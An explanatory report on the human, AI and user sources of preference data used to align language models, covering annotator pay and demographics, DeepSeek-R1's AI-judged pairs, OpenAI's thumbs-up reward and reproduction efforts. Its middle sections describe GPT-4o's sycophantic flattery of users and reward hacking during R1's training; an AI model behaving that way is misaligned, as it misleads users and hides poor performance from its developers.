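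The InstructGPT paper tested whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the 40 annotators who produced its training data. A second group, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the first group did. This is good evidence that the model's appeal extends beyond the first group. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence about the preferences of people those vendors do not recruit.

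### A few people can supply most of the judgments

The number of annotators is a weak guide to the range of opinion in a dataset if some of them do far more work than others. OpenAI reported how the work was divided for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web. The data included both sample answers and comparisons. Ten contractors from Upwork provided about 25% of it, and 46 from the vendor Surge AI provided about 75%. The five busiest people provided about half of the data, an average of about 10% each, compared with about 1% each for the other 51.

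*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, for its early assistant, Anthropic invited US-based workers who held the "master" qualification on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data.

The concentration can be expressed as the chance that two randomly chosen comparisons came from the same person. If annotator i supplied a share s_i of the data, then

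P(same person) = Σ s_i².

If n people do equal amounts of work, the chance that two randomly chosen data points come from the same person is 1/n. If each of Anthropic's 20 busiest workers supplied 4% of the data, the chance was at least 20 × 0.04², or 3.2%, the same as for 31 equal contributors. For *WebGPT*, which had 56 contributors, it was at least 5.5%, the same as for 18 equal contributors. Unequal shares among the busiest workers would raise the chance, making both teams effectively smaller.

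Anthropic evaluated these 20 or so workers mainly on the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It assumed that people who wrote well and chose interesting topics would also be better at judging which response was more helpful. It kept a list of selected workers and corresponded with them by email and in a shared chat channel. It also hired people on Upwork, but MTurk workers accounted for about 80% of the datasets.

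Anthropic also tried MTurk's general and international workers and found the quality of their data considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Its decision to rely on US-based workers, which shaped whose preferences the model learned, therefore rested on fairly thin evidence.

Anthropic told the workers it selected to reward only helpful and honest responses, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

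A companion project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), gives more detail about a similar workforce. Its participants attacked a model to provoke harmful answers, which differs from ordinary preference annotation. Anthropic recruited 324 US-based workers, 307 of them from MTurk, and about 50 people carried out some 80% of the attacks. Only 115 of the 324 answered a demographic survey. Anthropic collected the answers anonymously, which protects workers but kept it from examining whether people from different groups attacked the model differently. The survey also counts each respondent equally, however many attacks they made, so a missing answer from one of the 50 busiest people leaves out far more of the data than a missing answer from anyone else.

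### What developers say about pay

Pay affects who accepts the work and how long they can spend on each comparison. The pay statements in the table below are hard to compare because some give an amount and others give only a standard.

| Project | Work | Published information on pay |
|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | Sample answers and comparisons | By hours worked, not by task |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Sample answers and comparisons | 17 of 19 survey respondents agreed that their pay was fair |
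| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Comparisons | Above California's minimum wage |
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Attacks on a model | $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations on MTurk |
| *Safe RLHF* (2023) | Preference data on helpfulness and safety | Estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour |
| *STAR* (2024) | Attacks on models, and annotation of the results | At or above the local living wage |
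| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Comparisons, safety evaluation and adversarial testing | "Fair and ethical compensation" |

Readers can work out an hourly wage from a per-task payment only if they know how long the task takes. An MTurk worker who finished two sets of five conversations in an hour would have earned $15 to $19, and one who finished a single set would have earned half as much. A slower model also lowers the hourly wage if the rate per task stays the same. Anthropic raised workers' pay after they reported that one type of model took longer to respond.

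Anthropic's stated minimum compares well with typical pay on MTurk. According to *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), which draws on a 2018 study, MTurk workers earned a median of $1.77 an hour and a mean of $3.13. Amazon required a minimum of one cent per task, however long the task took. Those figures describe the platform as a whole, so knowing that a developer used MTurk is not enough to determine what its annotators earned.

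*Safe RLHF*, an academic project, is unusual in giving both a wage and a local comparison. The lower end of its wage range is slightly below the US federal minimum of $7.25, but the paper puts the range at about 2 to 2.6 times the local hourly average, which implies an average of about $3.55. Whether the pay seems low or generous may depend on which of these figures a reader sees. The wages are estimates from the contract with the project's data partner, which is weaker evidence than payment records. The paper also reports eight-hour weekdays, free weekends and regular in-person meetings to reduce stress.

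### Anthropic's standards for vendors

Anthropic discloses less about pay in its current system cards than in its 2022 papers, but it does mention working conditions. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces and that follow its "crowd worker wellness standards". It adds that its procurement contracts set out the details.

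The 2025 card for Claude 4 used almost the same wording but was more specific about where readers could find those details. It named Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), a published standard contract between Anthropic and the company that provides a service, which took effect on June 18, 2024. The newer wording, "procurement contracts", could include this agreement or refer to private ones, so it gives an outsider less to look up. The change isn't evidence that Anthropic has weakened the standards.

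Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 index assessment, quotes a contract clause that says companies providing crowd work must "comply with the minimum expectations" in Anthropic's wellbeing standards and "consider implementing best practices". A vendor could satisfy the second requirement by considering the practices and rejecting them. Because the contract is between two companies, a worker who thought a vendor had broken the standards would apparently depend on Anthropic or the vendor to act.

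The Stanford team credited Anthropic with significant information about labor protections, but found nothing on what workers earn. Its indicator asks for three things:

- pay, in dollars or the local currency;
- each country where at least 25% of the workers live;
- the protections in place.

The two-sentence sample answer for this indicator describes an imaginary company. Its internal team in the United States earns $20 an hour, and its unnamed vendor in Kenya pays 15,000 Kenyan shillings a month.

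The same report includes a statement that Anthropic gets human-generated data from internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. So crowd workers may not be the only people who produce such data for Claude. The statement covers all human-generated data, so it doesn't specify which group makes the comparisons.

Like OpenAI and Google, Anthropic gives no number, country or wage for the annotators behind its current models.

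When developers treat a project as research, they can publish a demographic profile of its annotators without identifying individuals. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind paper on a method for attacking language models systematically, reports 3,236 hours of work, split almost evenly between attacks and annotation. All participants lived in the United States, and the paper breaks them down by ethnicity, gender, age, disability and religion. For example, 55% were white, 24% Black or African American, 13% Hispanic and 7% Asian. These participants did not produce the preference data for Gemini.

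### What outsiders have found out about vendors

Some of the best-known facts about annotators' pay come from journalists. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that the outsourcing company Sama had paid Kenyan workers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax for work on OpenAI contracts. Under the contracts, which were worth about $200,000 in total, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, so workers took home roughly 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered its other costs and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. OpenAI confirmed that workers in Kenya had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content.

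These workers labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train that tool. They did not choose the better of two responses, so their wages are not evidence of what InstructGPT's annotators earned. But the case does show that the price a developer pays a vendor can be several times the worker's wage, so even a published contract price would not establish what annotators earn.

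Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates companies on fair work, assessed online work platforms rather than individual AI projects. It gave 17 platforms scores out of 10. Three scored 8 and two scored 7, but nine scored 2 or less. For three of those nine, Fairwork found no evidence that they met any of its ten criteria. A low score can therefore reflect poor conditions or a lack of evidence about them. The platforms also handle work such as translation and academic surveys, so the scores aren't specific to preference annotation.

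In a separate report on the data vendor Appen, Fairwork (2025) finds that labour protections in the Philippines' outsourcing sector often fail to address living wages, job strain and job security. It also notes that a network of workers in the industry has called for stronger legal protection. Filipinos were one of the two largest nationalities in the InstructGPT survey, so local labour law could affect the people who make comparisons. But sector-wide problems do not show how a particular developer or vendor treats its annotators. An outsider would first have to know which vendor the developer used, and in which country, to find that out.

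### How academic papers compare

Academic researchers report some details about annotators more often than others. *Who Annotates in NLP?* examined papers published from 2018 to 2025 in leading venues for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The team searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and found 1,995 candidate papers. Of these, 1,603 contained usable descriptions of annotation, covering 2,667 tasks. The team counted tasks separately because one paper may use crowd workers for one task and experts for another.

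Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the information. To test the model, 12 researchers coded a separate set of 41 papers by hand and resolved their disagreements. The model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time. The researchers' initial answers matched one another 79.2% of the time.

The table gives the share of tasks for which a paper reported each detail.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
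|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment source | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Usable annotation guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Specific rate of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |

Every rate rose, but most papers still omitted most of these details. The high rate for recruitment is less impressive than it looks, because a paper needed only to say that its annotators were, for example, crowd workers, students or the authors themselves. The audit reports a similarly high rate for expertise, 86.5%, but this includes the roughly 40% of tasks that required no special knowledge. Papers described annotators' actual level of expertise for only about 47% of all tasks.

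The low figures are probably more reliable than the high ones. In the test on hand-coded papers, the model's agreement with the researchers, corrected for chance, was more than 0.85 for age and gender and 0.78 for rates of pay, but 0.38 for recruitment. The search terms favoured papers that mention human annotation prominently, so the rates across the field may be lower. Only about 13% of the tasks involved comparisons or other preference judgments, so the rates mostly describe other work, such as labelling the sentiment of a text.

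Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model's output consistently reported less about them than papers that built a dataset. Developers' reports can easily say little about annotators too, because they focus on the model being released and treat annotation as a means to an end.

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions crowd workers, so it would count as reporting the recruitment source under the audit's definitions. It would get no credit for any other row of the table. OpenAI's older InstructGPT paper would get credit for almost every row except the rate of pay. That is more than academic papers usually disclose, while the current cards disclose less than academic papers do, even though academic papers are not a high standard.

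The audit also offers some evidence on whether a checklist improves reporting. In 2022, the field's main professional association began asking authors to complete a checklist that included questions about annotation and ethics. Reporting had already been improving, and afterwards it improved more slowly, with no sudden gain. This does not prove that the checklist failed, because other things changed in the same period.

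### What missing demographics conceal

Leaving out annotators' backgrounds matters when different groups prefer different responses. For example, if 80% of one group prefer response A to response B but only 30% of another group do, the overall result depends on how many annotators come from each group.

| Share of annotators from the first group | Overall preference for A | Score lead for A in a reward model |
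|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |

The last column uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the lead is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Training would push the language model clearly toward A if most annotators came from the first group, and toward B if most came from the second. No annotator in the example changes their mind or makes a mistake, and the stored comparisons have the same format in each case. A larger dataset would not help, because it would only estimate the preferences of the same mix of people more precisely.

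Research on related judgments suggests that who annotators are affects how they label. *Who Annotates in NLP?* cites one study in which annotators' demographic characteristics influenced what they considered offensive, and another in which their social and political attitudes affected how they labelled sexism and misogyny. The effect may be smaller for everyday requests, since two groups that disagree about whether a remark is offensive may well agree on which answer better explains how to repair a bicycle.

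Kirk and colleagues (2024) designed PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators, to show differences in preferences. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and linked their survey answers to their ratings of responses from 21 language models. A researcher can therefore select the ratings of one region or age group and check whether the preferred model changes. This isn't possible with the anonymous surveys by OpenAI and Anthropic, which give percentages for the whole team and aren't linked to ratings.

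Meta's Community Alignment dataset addresses a further problem, which is that annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, describes a study of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. Their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models did. If two responses to a question about family duties both put individual freedom first, an annotator who would put parents' wishes first can't express that preference. The annotator will choose the clearer or more polite response, and the data will seem to show that they agree with putting freedom first.

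The team therefore generated sets of responses that deliberately expressed different values, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in the five countries. On this evidence, a reader would need to know how varied the responses were, as well as the annotators' demographics, to judge whether a dataset captured different groups' preferences. Meta published the annotators' countries for this research dataset, but gives no comparable breakdown for the human feedback behind its own Muse models.

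Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to annotators from that group. To do this, the developer must know which comparisons those annotators made, which an anonymous survey of the team cannot show.

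## How much of the feedback now comes from AI models and users?

Paid annotators are only one source of the feedback that developers train on, and nobody outside the companies knows how large their share still is. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and expects AI feedback to do more of the work. Many teams new to RLHF already skip human data and use AI feedback or a reward model trained by someone else.

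The Chinese company DeepSeek has published an unusually full account of how it uses AI feedback. For its R1 model, DeepSeek had another of its models choose the better response in each of 66,000 pairs. It then trained a reward model on these choices and used it "to capture human preferences".

| Source | Who or what judges | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | A person following the developer's instructions | A choice between responses, or a ranking |
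| AI feedback | A model following written criteria | A choice or a score |
| Automatic checks | A program | A pass or a fail, which the developer can turn into a pair |
| User signals | A customer, usually without instructions | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between responses |

### Three alternatives to paid annotators

Automatic checks work where a program can decide whether a response is right. In mathematics, a developer can pair a response that reaches the known answer with one that doesn't, and store the correct one as the chosen response. Lambert's other example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer gives a model the request with and without the letter rule, then stores both poems under the full request and marks the one written with the rule as chosen. The record looks like an annotator's choice, but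 nobody has to read either poem, and it shows only which request produced which poem.

AI feedback also covers tasks with no single right answer. Some of the written criteria are general, such as whether an answer is helpful and concise. Others form a rubric, a list of requirements that can be specific to one prompt. Under a rubric for summarizing a rental contract, an answer might earn points for stating the rent and the notice period.

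The Chinese company Moonshot AI had Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025, judge its own responses by comparing them in pairs, according to its report on the model. Kimi K2 applied general rubrics, rubrics meant to stop it from gaming the reward, and rubrics that Moonshot's data team had written for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot had first trained the model to judge responses, using a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. Some of the judgments in those datasets may have come from people, so the model's grading of itself may still have depended partly on human comparisons.

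User signals come from people using a product rather than people hired to give feedback. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally show two responses and ask users to pick the better one. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT in which the two responses had nearly the same content, so OpenAI would have learned little from the choice. Some companies train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models. Methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization also let developers train directly on a thumbs-down for a single response, with no comparison.

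### How DeepSeek labelled the pairs for R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe two reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek built the helpfulness data in five steps:

1. It gathered prompts that did not call for long reasoning, from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data.
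2. It gave DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, each prompt with two candidate responses and asked which was better.
3. It asked four times per pair, randomly deciding each time which response to label A and which B.
4. It averaged the four judgments and kept the pair only if the difference in score was greater than 1.
5. It made sure that chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers.

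This produced the 66,000 pairs. The paper's supplement includes the full instructions to the judge, DeepSeek-V3. The model had to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, and correct any mistakes. It then considered whether each candidate was helpful, relevant and concise, whether it was creative where the task called for it, and whether it lacked important information. Last, it chose one of five verdicts, ranging from A being "significantly better" to B being "significantly better", with a tie in the middle. Outsiders therefore know more about DeepSeek's instructions to this judge than about the instructions Anthropic, Google or OpenAI give the people who compare responses for their current models.

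The filter is harder to copy, because DeepSeek does not explain how it turned verdicts into numbers. For example, it could have counted "significantly better" as 2, "slightly better" as 1 and a tie as 0, with negative numbers for verdicts in favour of the other response.

| Four verdicts | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | Dropped |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1.00 | Dropped |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | Kept |
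| 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.25 | Kept |

Under this scoring, the filter would drop a pair if all four verdicts were that A was slightly better, but keep it if a verdict favored B. By contrast, Nvidia's filter for HelpSteer2-Preference dropped a pair if the three judgments it kept differed on the winner.

Random ordering also leaves some bias in the data. If DeepSeek drew the order independently each time, one pair in eight had the same order in all four judgments. A judge that tends to favour the first response would tend to favour the same response all four times, making the pair more likely to show a clear difference and pass the filter. DeepSeek could have avoided this by putting each response first in two of the four judgments.

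Four judgments by one model are also less informative than one judgment from each of four people. Averaging removes some of the random variation in the verdicts, but if DeepSeek-V3 overrates confident answers, it will probably do so all four times. Writing its own answer first could help the model notice errors, but it could also lead the model to accept a candidate that makes the same mistake as its own answer. DeepSeek gives no figure for how often the verdicts matched people's choices, which would be the most direct test of whether the data captured human preferences.

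For safety, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines, but it does not specify whether people or models marked them. It says the safety model learned from individual responses, not pairs. But in the supplement, DeepSeek describes both reward models as trained on "ranked responses", which fits the helpfulness data but not the safety data. Readers can therefore tell that a model labelled all the helpfulness pairs, but not what share of R1's total feedback came from AI.

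### What people did for R1

According to the published account, DeepSeek-V3 decided which of two responses was more helpful, while people helped make and check the examples that R1 imitated. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning produced by an earlier version, R1-Zero, in a more conversational style. DeepSeek gave these rewrites as examples to a language model, which rewrote more reasoning in the same way, and people checked the results. Annotators also checked outputs for tasks such as writing and translation.

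Human annotators helped to train R1, but many readers would take this to mean that the annotators compared responses. In May 2025, before DeepSeek had published its account of who labelled R1's response pairs, *HelpSteer3-Preference* listed DeepSeek's models among those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### From preprint to journal article

DeepSeek first described R1 in a January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which said little about the preference data except that the pairs and prompts had a similar distribution to those for DeepSeek-V3. The peer-reviewed version came out in Nature in September.

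| Detail | January preprint | September article and supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of helpfulness pairs | Not stated | 66,000 |
| Who chose the better response | Not stated | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Instructions to the judge | Not stated | Full prompt |
| Filtering | Not stated | Score threshold and balanced lengths; amount removed not stated |
| Origin of the prompts | Not stated | Public datasets and consenting users; shares not stated |
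| Models that wrote the responses | Not stated | Not clearly stated |
| Safety data | Not stated | 106,000 prompts; annotators not stated |

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to reviewers by clarifying what kinds of data it had used and adding information about safety. The new details about preference data fit that description, so peer review probably prompted some of them. It is unclear from the two versions which details reviewers requested and which DeepSeek would have added anyway. A journal can require such clarifications before publishing a paper, but a company that publishes its own system card faces no comparable requirement.

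The Nature article still left large gaps. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a published commentary that objects to "opaque training data disclosure" and to the difficulty of reproducing the work. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek no credit for identifying its main public datasets. The Nature article mentions public datasets as a source of prompts, but a team would need their names to rebuild the 66,000 pairs.

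### A share of what?

DeepSeek's published details about R1 show why there is no single figure for the share of feedback that comes from AI. The table gives the prompts for R1's reinforcement learning.

| Type of prompt | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Coding, including bug fixes | 25,000 | Test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
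| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| Helpfulness | 66,000 | Reward model |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Reward model |

Programs could check the responses to 88,000 of these 166,000 prompts, or 53%. Reward models scored the responses to the other 47%. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training tasks because it found their correctness hard to determine.

DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps (24%) in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning. It used none in the first stage, so their share of steps across both stages was lower.

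DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training against the reward model could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without doing what its developer wants. In a run of about 700 steps described in the supplement, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell, which is good evidence that the reward had stopped tracking programming ability. DeepSeek also warns that such a model can drift away from what people prefer, but this experiment did not measure that.

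Those 400 steps may still have had a large effect on how R1 responds to users. During the last stage, its scores on two benchmarks of chat responses rose from 75.6 to 92.3 (Arena-Hard) and from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0). Its scores in mathematics and coding mostly changed much less.

These gains are weaker evidence about human preferences than they appear, because DeepSeek trained R1 on one model's judgments and tested it on another's. Both benchmarks used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. For Arena-Hard, the two judges also had similar instructions, since DeepSeek had taken the format of its own judge's instructions from that benchmark.

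DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for sticking to one language, because the model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek calculated the share of words in the target language and added this to the other rewards. In an experiment on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek kept it anyway, saying that it "aligns with human preferences" by making the text easier to read. That is plausible, but no annotators compared responses to produce this reward.

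### OpenAI's thumbs-up reward

After an update went wrong, OpenAI disclosed how it used feedback from users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing a version of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began to withdraw the update on April 28.

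In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI did not show that they would have caused it alone.

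A simple example shows how one reward can weaken another. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while the reward based on users' ratings gives the flattering answer 2 points more. If the developer takes a weighted average and w is the weight on users' ratings, the honest answer leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w.

At a weight of 30%, the honest answer leads by 0.1 points. Raising the weight to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so training pushes the model toward flattery instead, even though users' opinions and both rewards' scores are unchanged. Readers would need the weights to predict the result, but OpenAI did not publish them. It also left out the number of ratings and the source of the judgments behind its primary reward.

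OpenAI's tests before the release had a related weakness. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but OpenAI evaluates such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with choices between two responses and patterns of use. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people would probably do well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and gave more weight to the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

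OpenAI's two posts on the incident leave some doubt about how new the practice was. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models to apply its principles, which sounds like a standing practice. In the longer post, it described the reward based on ratings as an addition in the April update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but the posts do not explain the difference.

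The longer post also lists what OpenAI considers when choosing rewards: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. A program could assess some of these, and annotators, AI judges or users could assess others. OpenAI did not say who or what assesses each one, and its 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is no clearer about who or what does the "grading".

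### Votes and prompts from Chatbot Arena

Developers can also learn from people who use someone else's website. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt and receives responses from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for one, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and then sees the models' names. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. The votes are human comparisons, but the voters are volunteers who follow their own idea of a good answer.

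These prompts and votes are useful for training as well as ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models combined 29.7%. A developer that serves its own model can see the prompts that visitors send to it, so it gets more data if it has more models on the site or if they appear more often. Developers could also test unreleased models there, and the paper identified 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4.

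To estimate how useful the Arena data were, the team trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of them. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture.

The Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's claims. They said that any developer could submit models as long as the site had capacity, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. They also objected that the 112% gain came from a benchmark with an AI judge, not from votes on the site. That objection limits what the experiment can show about the public ranking, but it does not affect the estimates of who received the data. Equal rules for submitting models can still give the largest developers most of the prompts.

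Some Arena data are public, including the set Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Nano. The data a company collects when its own models appear on the site are harder to trace. If a system card mentions "user data" or "human preference" without naming a source, readers can't tell whether these data are included.

### What "human feedback" can refer to

The same few words can describe very different contributions from people.

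| Developer's wording | What people did | What produced the reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Human feedback" for InstructGPT | Ranked four to nine responses | A reward model trained on their rankings |
| A reward model for "human preferences" in DeepSeek-R1 | Wrote at least some of the prompts | A reward model trained on DeepSeek-V3's choices |
| A language reward that "aligns with human preferences" in DeepSeek-R1 | Chose the rule | A count of words |
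| "User feedback" for GPT-4o | Rated individual responses | A reward based on the ratings, combined with others |
| "Human-preference data" for Gemini 3 Pro | Not stated | Not stated |

Even exact numbers can mislead when a developer combines sources of feedback. Suppose a developer trains an AI judge on 10,000 comparisons made by annotators, then uses the judge to label another 990,000 pairs. The developer could accurately describe the dataset as 99% AI feedback, or as resting entirely on human preferences, because the judge learned from the annotators. To tell whose preferences the model learned, a reader would need to know who made the 10,000 comparisons and how often the judge agreed with those annotators on pairs it was not trained on.

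## Can outsiders rebuild an alignment pipeline from public documents?

Outsiders can sometimes get a long way without knowing whose preferences a model learned. How far depends on what they are trying to do.

| Aim | What an outsider needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a result | The original comparisons, the code and a comparable starting model | The same pattern of results |
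| Build a similar pipeline | A workable recipe and any good source of comparisons | A model that does about as well on chosen tests |
| Explain a model's behaviour | The comparisons behind that model, with instructions, filters and a record of who judged what | Correct predictions of how the model would change if the data changed |

Researchers have reproduced one of OpenAI's early results and built a pipeline that competes with Meta's, but they still cannot explain a leading closed model's behaviour in terms of its preference data.

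### Repeating OpenAI's summarization result

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced the main trends from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Huang's team chose this project over InstructGPT partly because summaries are short and bad ones usually have recognizable faults, such as invented facts.

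OpenAI had released most of what the team needed:

- 116,722 Reddit posts for training, with summaries written by people;
- 92,858 comparisons for training, each with the post, both summaries, the models that wrote them, a batch number and the annotator's choice;
- the code;
- a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters.

The team trained open models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. As in OpenAI's work, larger models did better at each stage. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released model.

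Even with the data and code, the team had to work out many details, and it wrote up 25 of them. One concerns the marker for the end of a text. Programmers often use the same marker to pad short examples to a fixed length. Because training ignores the padding, a model trained this way never learns to stop, so the team used a separate padding marker.

The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end marker, so an unfinished summary has no defined score. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's model always finished within the length limit. They suspect that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end marker. They also had to guess how OpenAI got 1 million training episodes out of 116,722 posts, and assumed that it went through the posts about 8.6 times. OpenAI's paper also misstated the formula for the reward model's initial weights, and Huang's team could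 correct the error only because the code was public.

The comparisons were harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found "limited documentation" of OpenAI's batches, even though the batches differed greatly. Their smallest reward model correctly predicted 77.1% of the choices in batch 13 but only 50.8% in batch 11, about the same as chance. Batch 11 may have had more closely matched pairs, different instructions or less careful annotators, but the released files don't show which.

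The dataset also records a number from 1 to 9 that the team interpreted as the annotator's confidence. The team was puzzled that its largest reward model did so well on choices with "very low" confidence.

| Recorded number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

A simpler reading is that 1 meant one summary was much better, 9 meant the other was, and the scale had no tie. That would explain why accuracy falls towards the middle of the scale from both ends and why no annotator entered a 5. If so, a careful team with the complete dataset misread one of its columns because the documentation lacked a sentence explaining it.

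Even with access to the comparisons, the team did not always get the same result. In two runs with the smallest model, the reward rose as intended, but GPT-3.5 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The model had learned to omit the spaces between words. The team also applied DPO to the same comparisons in the same order. At all three model sizes, DPO's implicit scores predicted held-out choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did.

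The study is good evidence that outsiders can repeat OpenAI's training. It is weaker evidence about people's preferences, because GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges in the final test. GPT-3.5's judgments can differ from people's. The smallest reward model, though trained on human choices, agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time. The team also collected no new comparisons, so it did not test whether other annotators following OpenAI's instructions would make similar choices.

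### Tülu 3: a new pipeline from partial recipes

Most developers don't release the preference comparisons outsiders would need to repeat their results. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena in November 2024 had public post-training data. Their team, mainly from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, therefore combined partial details from companies' reports with academic methods. They followed InstructGPT's basic order of training, using sample answers first and preferences second. For reinforcement learning, they adapted implementation details from earlier work by Huang, a member of the team.

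The starting point was Llama 3.1, in the version that Meta released before any post-training. The team then worked in four steps:

1. **Prompts.** It gathered more than 23 million prompts, most of them from one mathematics dataset, and used about 939,000 in the next step. Some came from real users' conversations with chatbots, some from volunteers or paid experts, and some from language models.
2. **Sample answers.** It trained the model to imitate written answers to these prompts.
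3. **Preferences.** For each prompt, four models from a varied pool wrote a response. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one. The team then applied a version of DPO.
4. **Automatic checks.** It ran reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction-following, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

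In the third step, the team used AI feedback instead of human comparisons. They took the method from UltraFeedback, an earlier public dataset, and added responses from their own partly trained model to make some of the data on-policy. This produced most of the 354,192 preference pairs. The team made another 19,890 pairs without a judge by having GPT-4o rewrite each prompt to relax one of its requirements, then using the answer to the easier prompt as the rejected response to the original.

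The team could have used some human judgments but decided against it. It left out Nvidia's HelpSteer2, one of the best-documented public sets of such judgments, because of doubts about the right to use its prompts. The prompts come from ShareGPT, whose users had not agreed to the use of their conversations in training.

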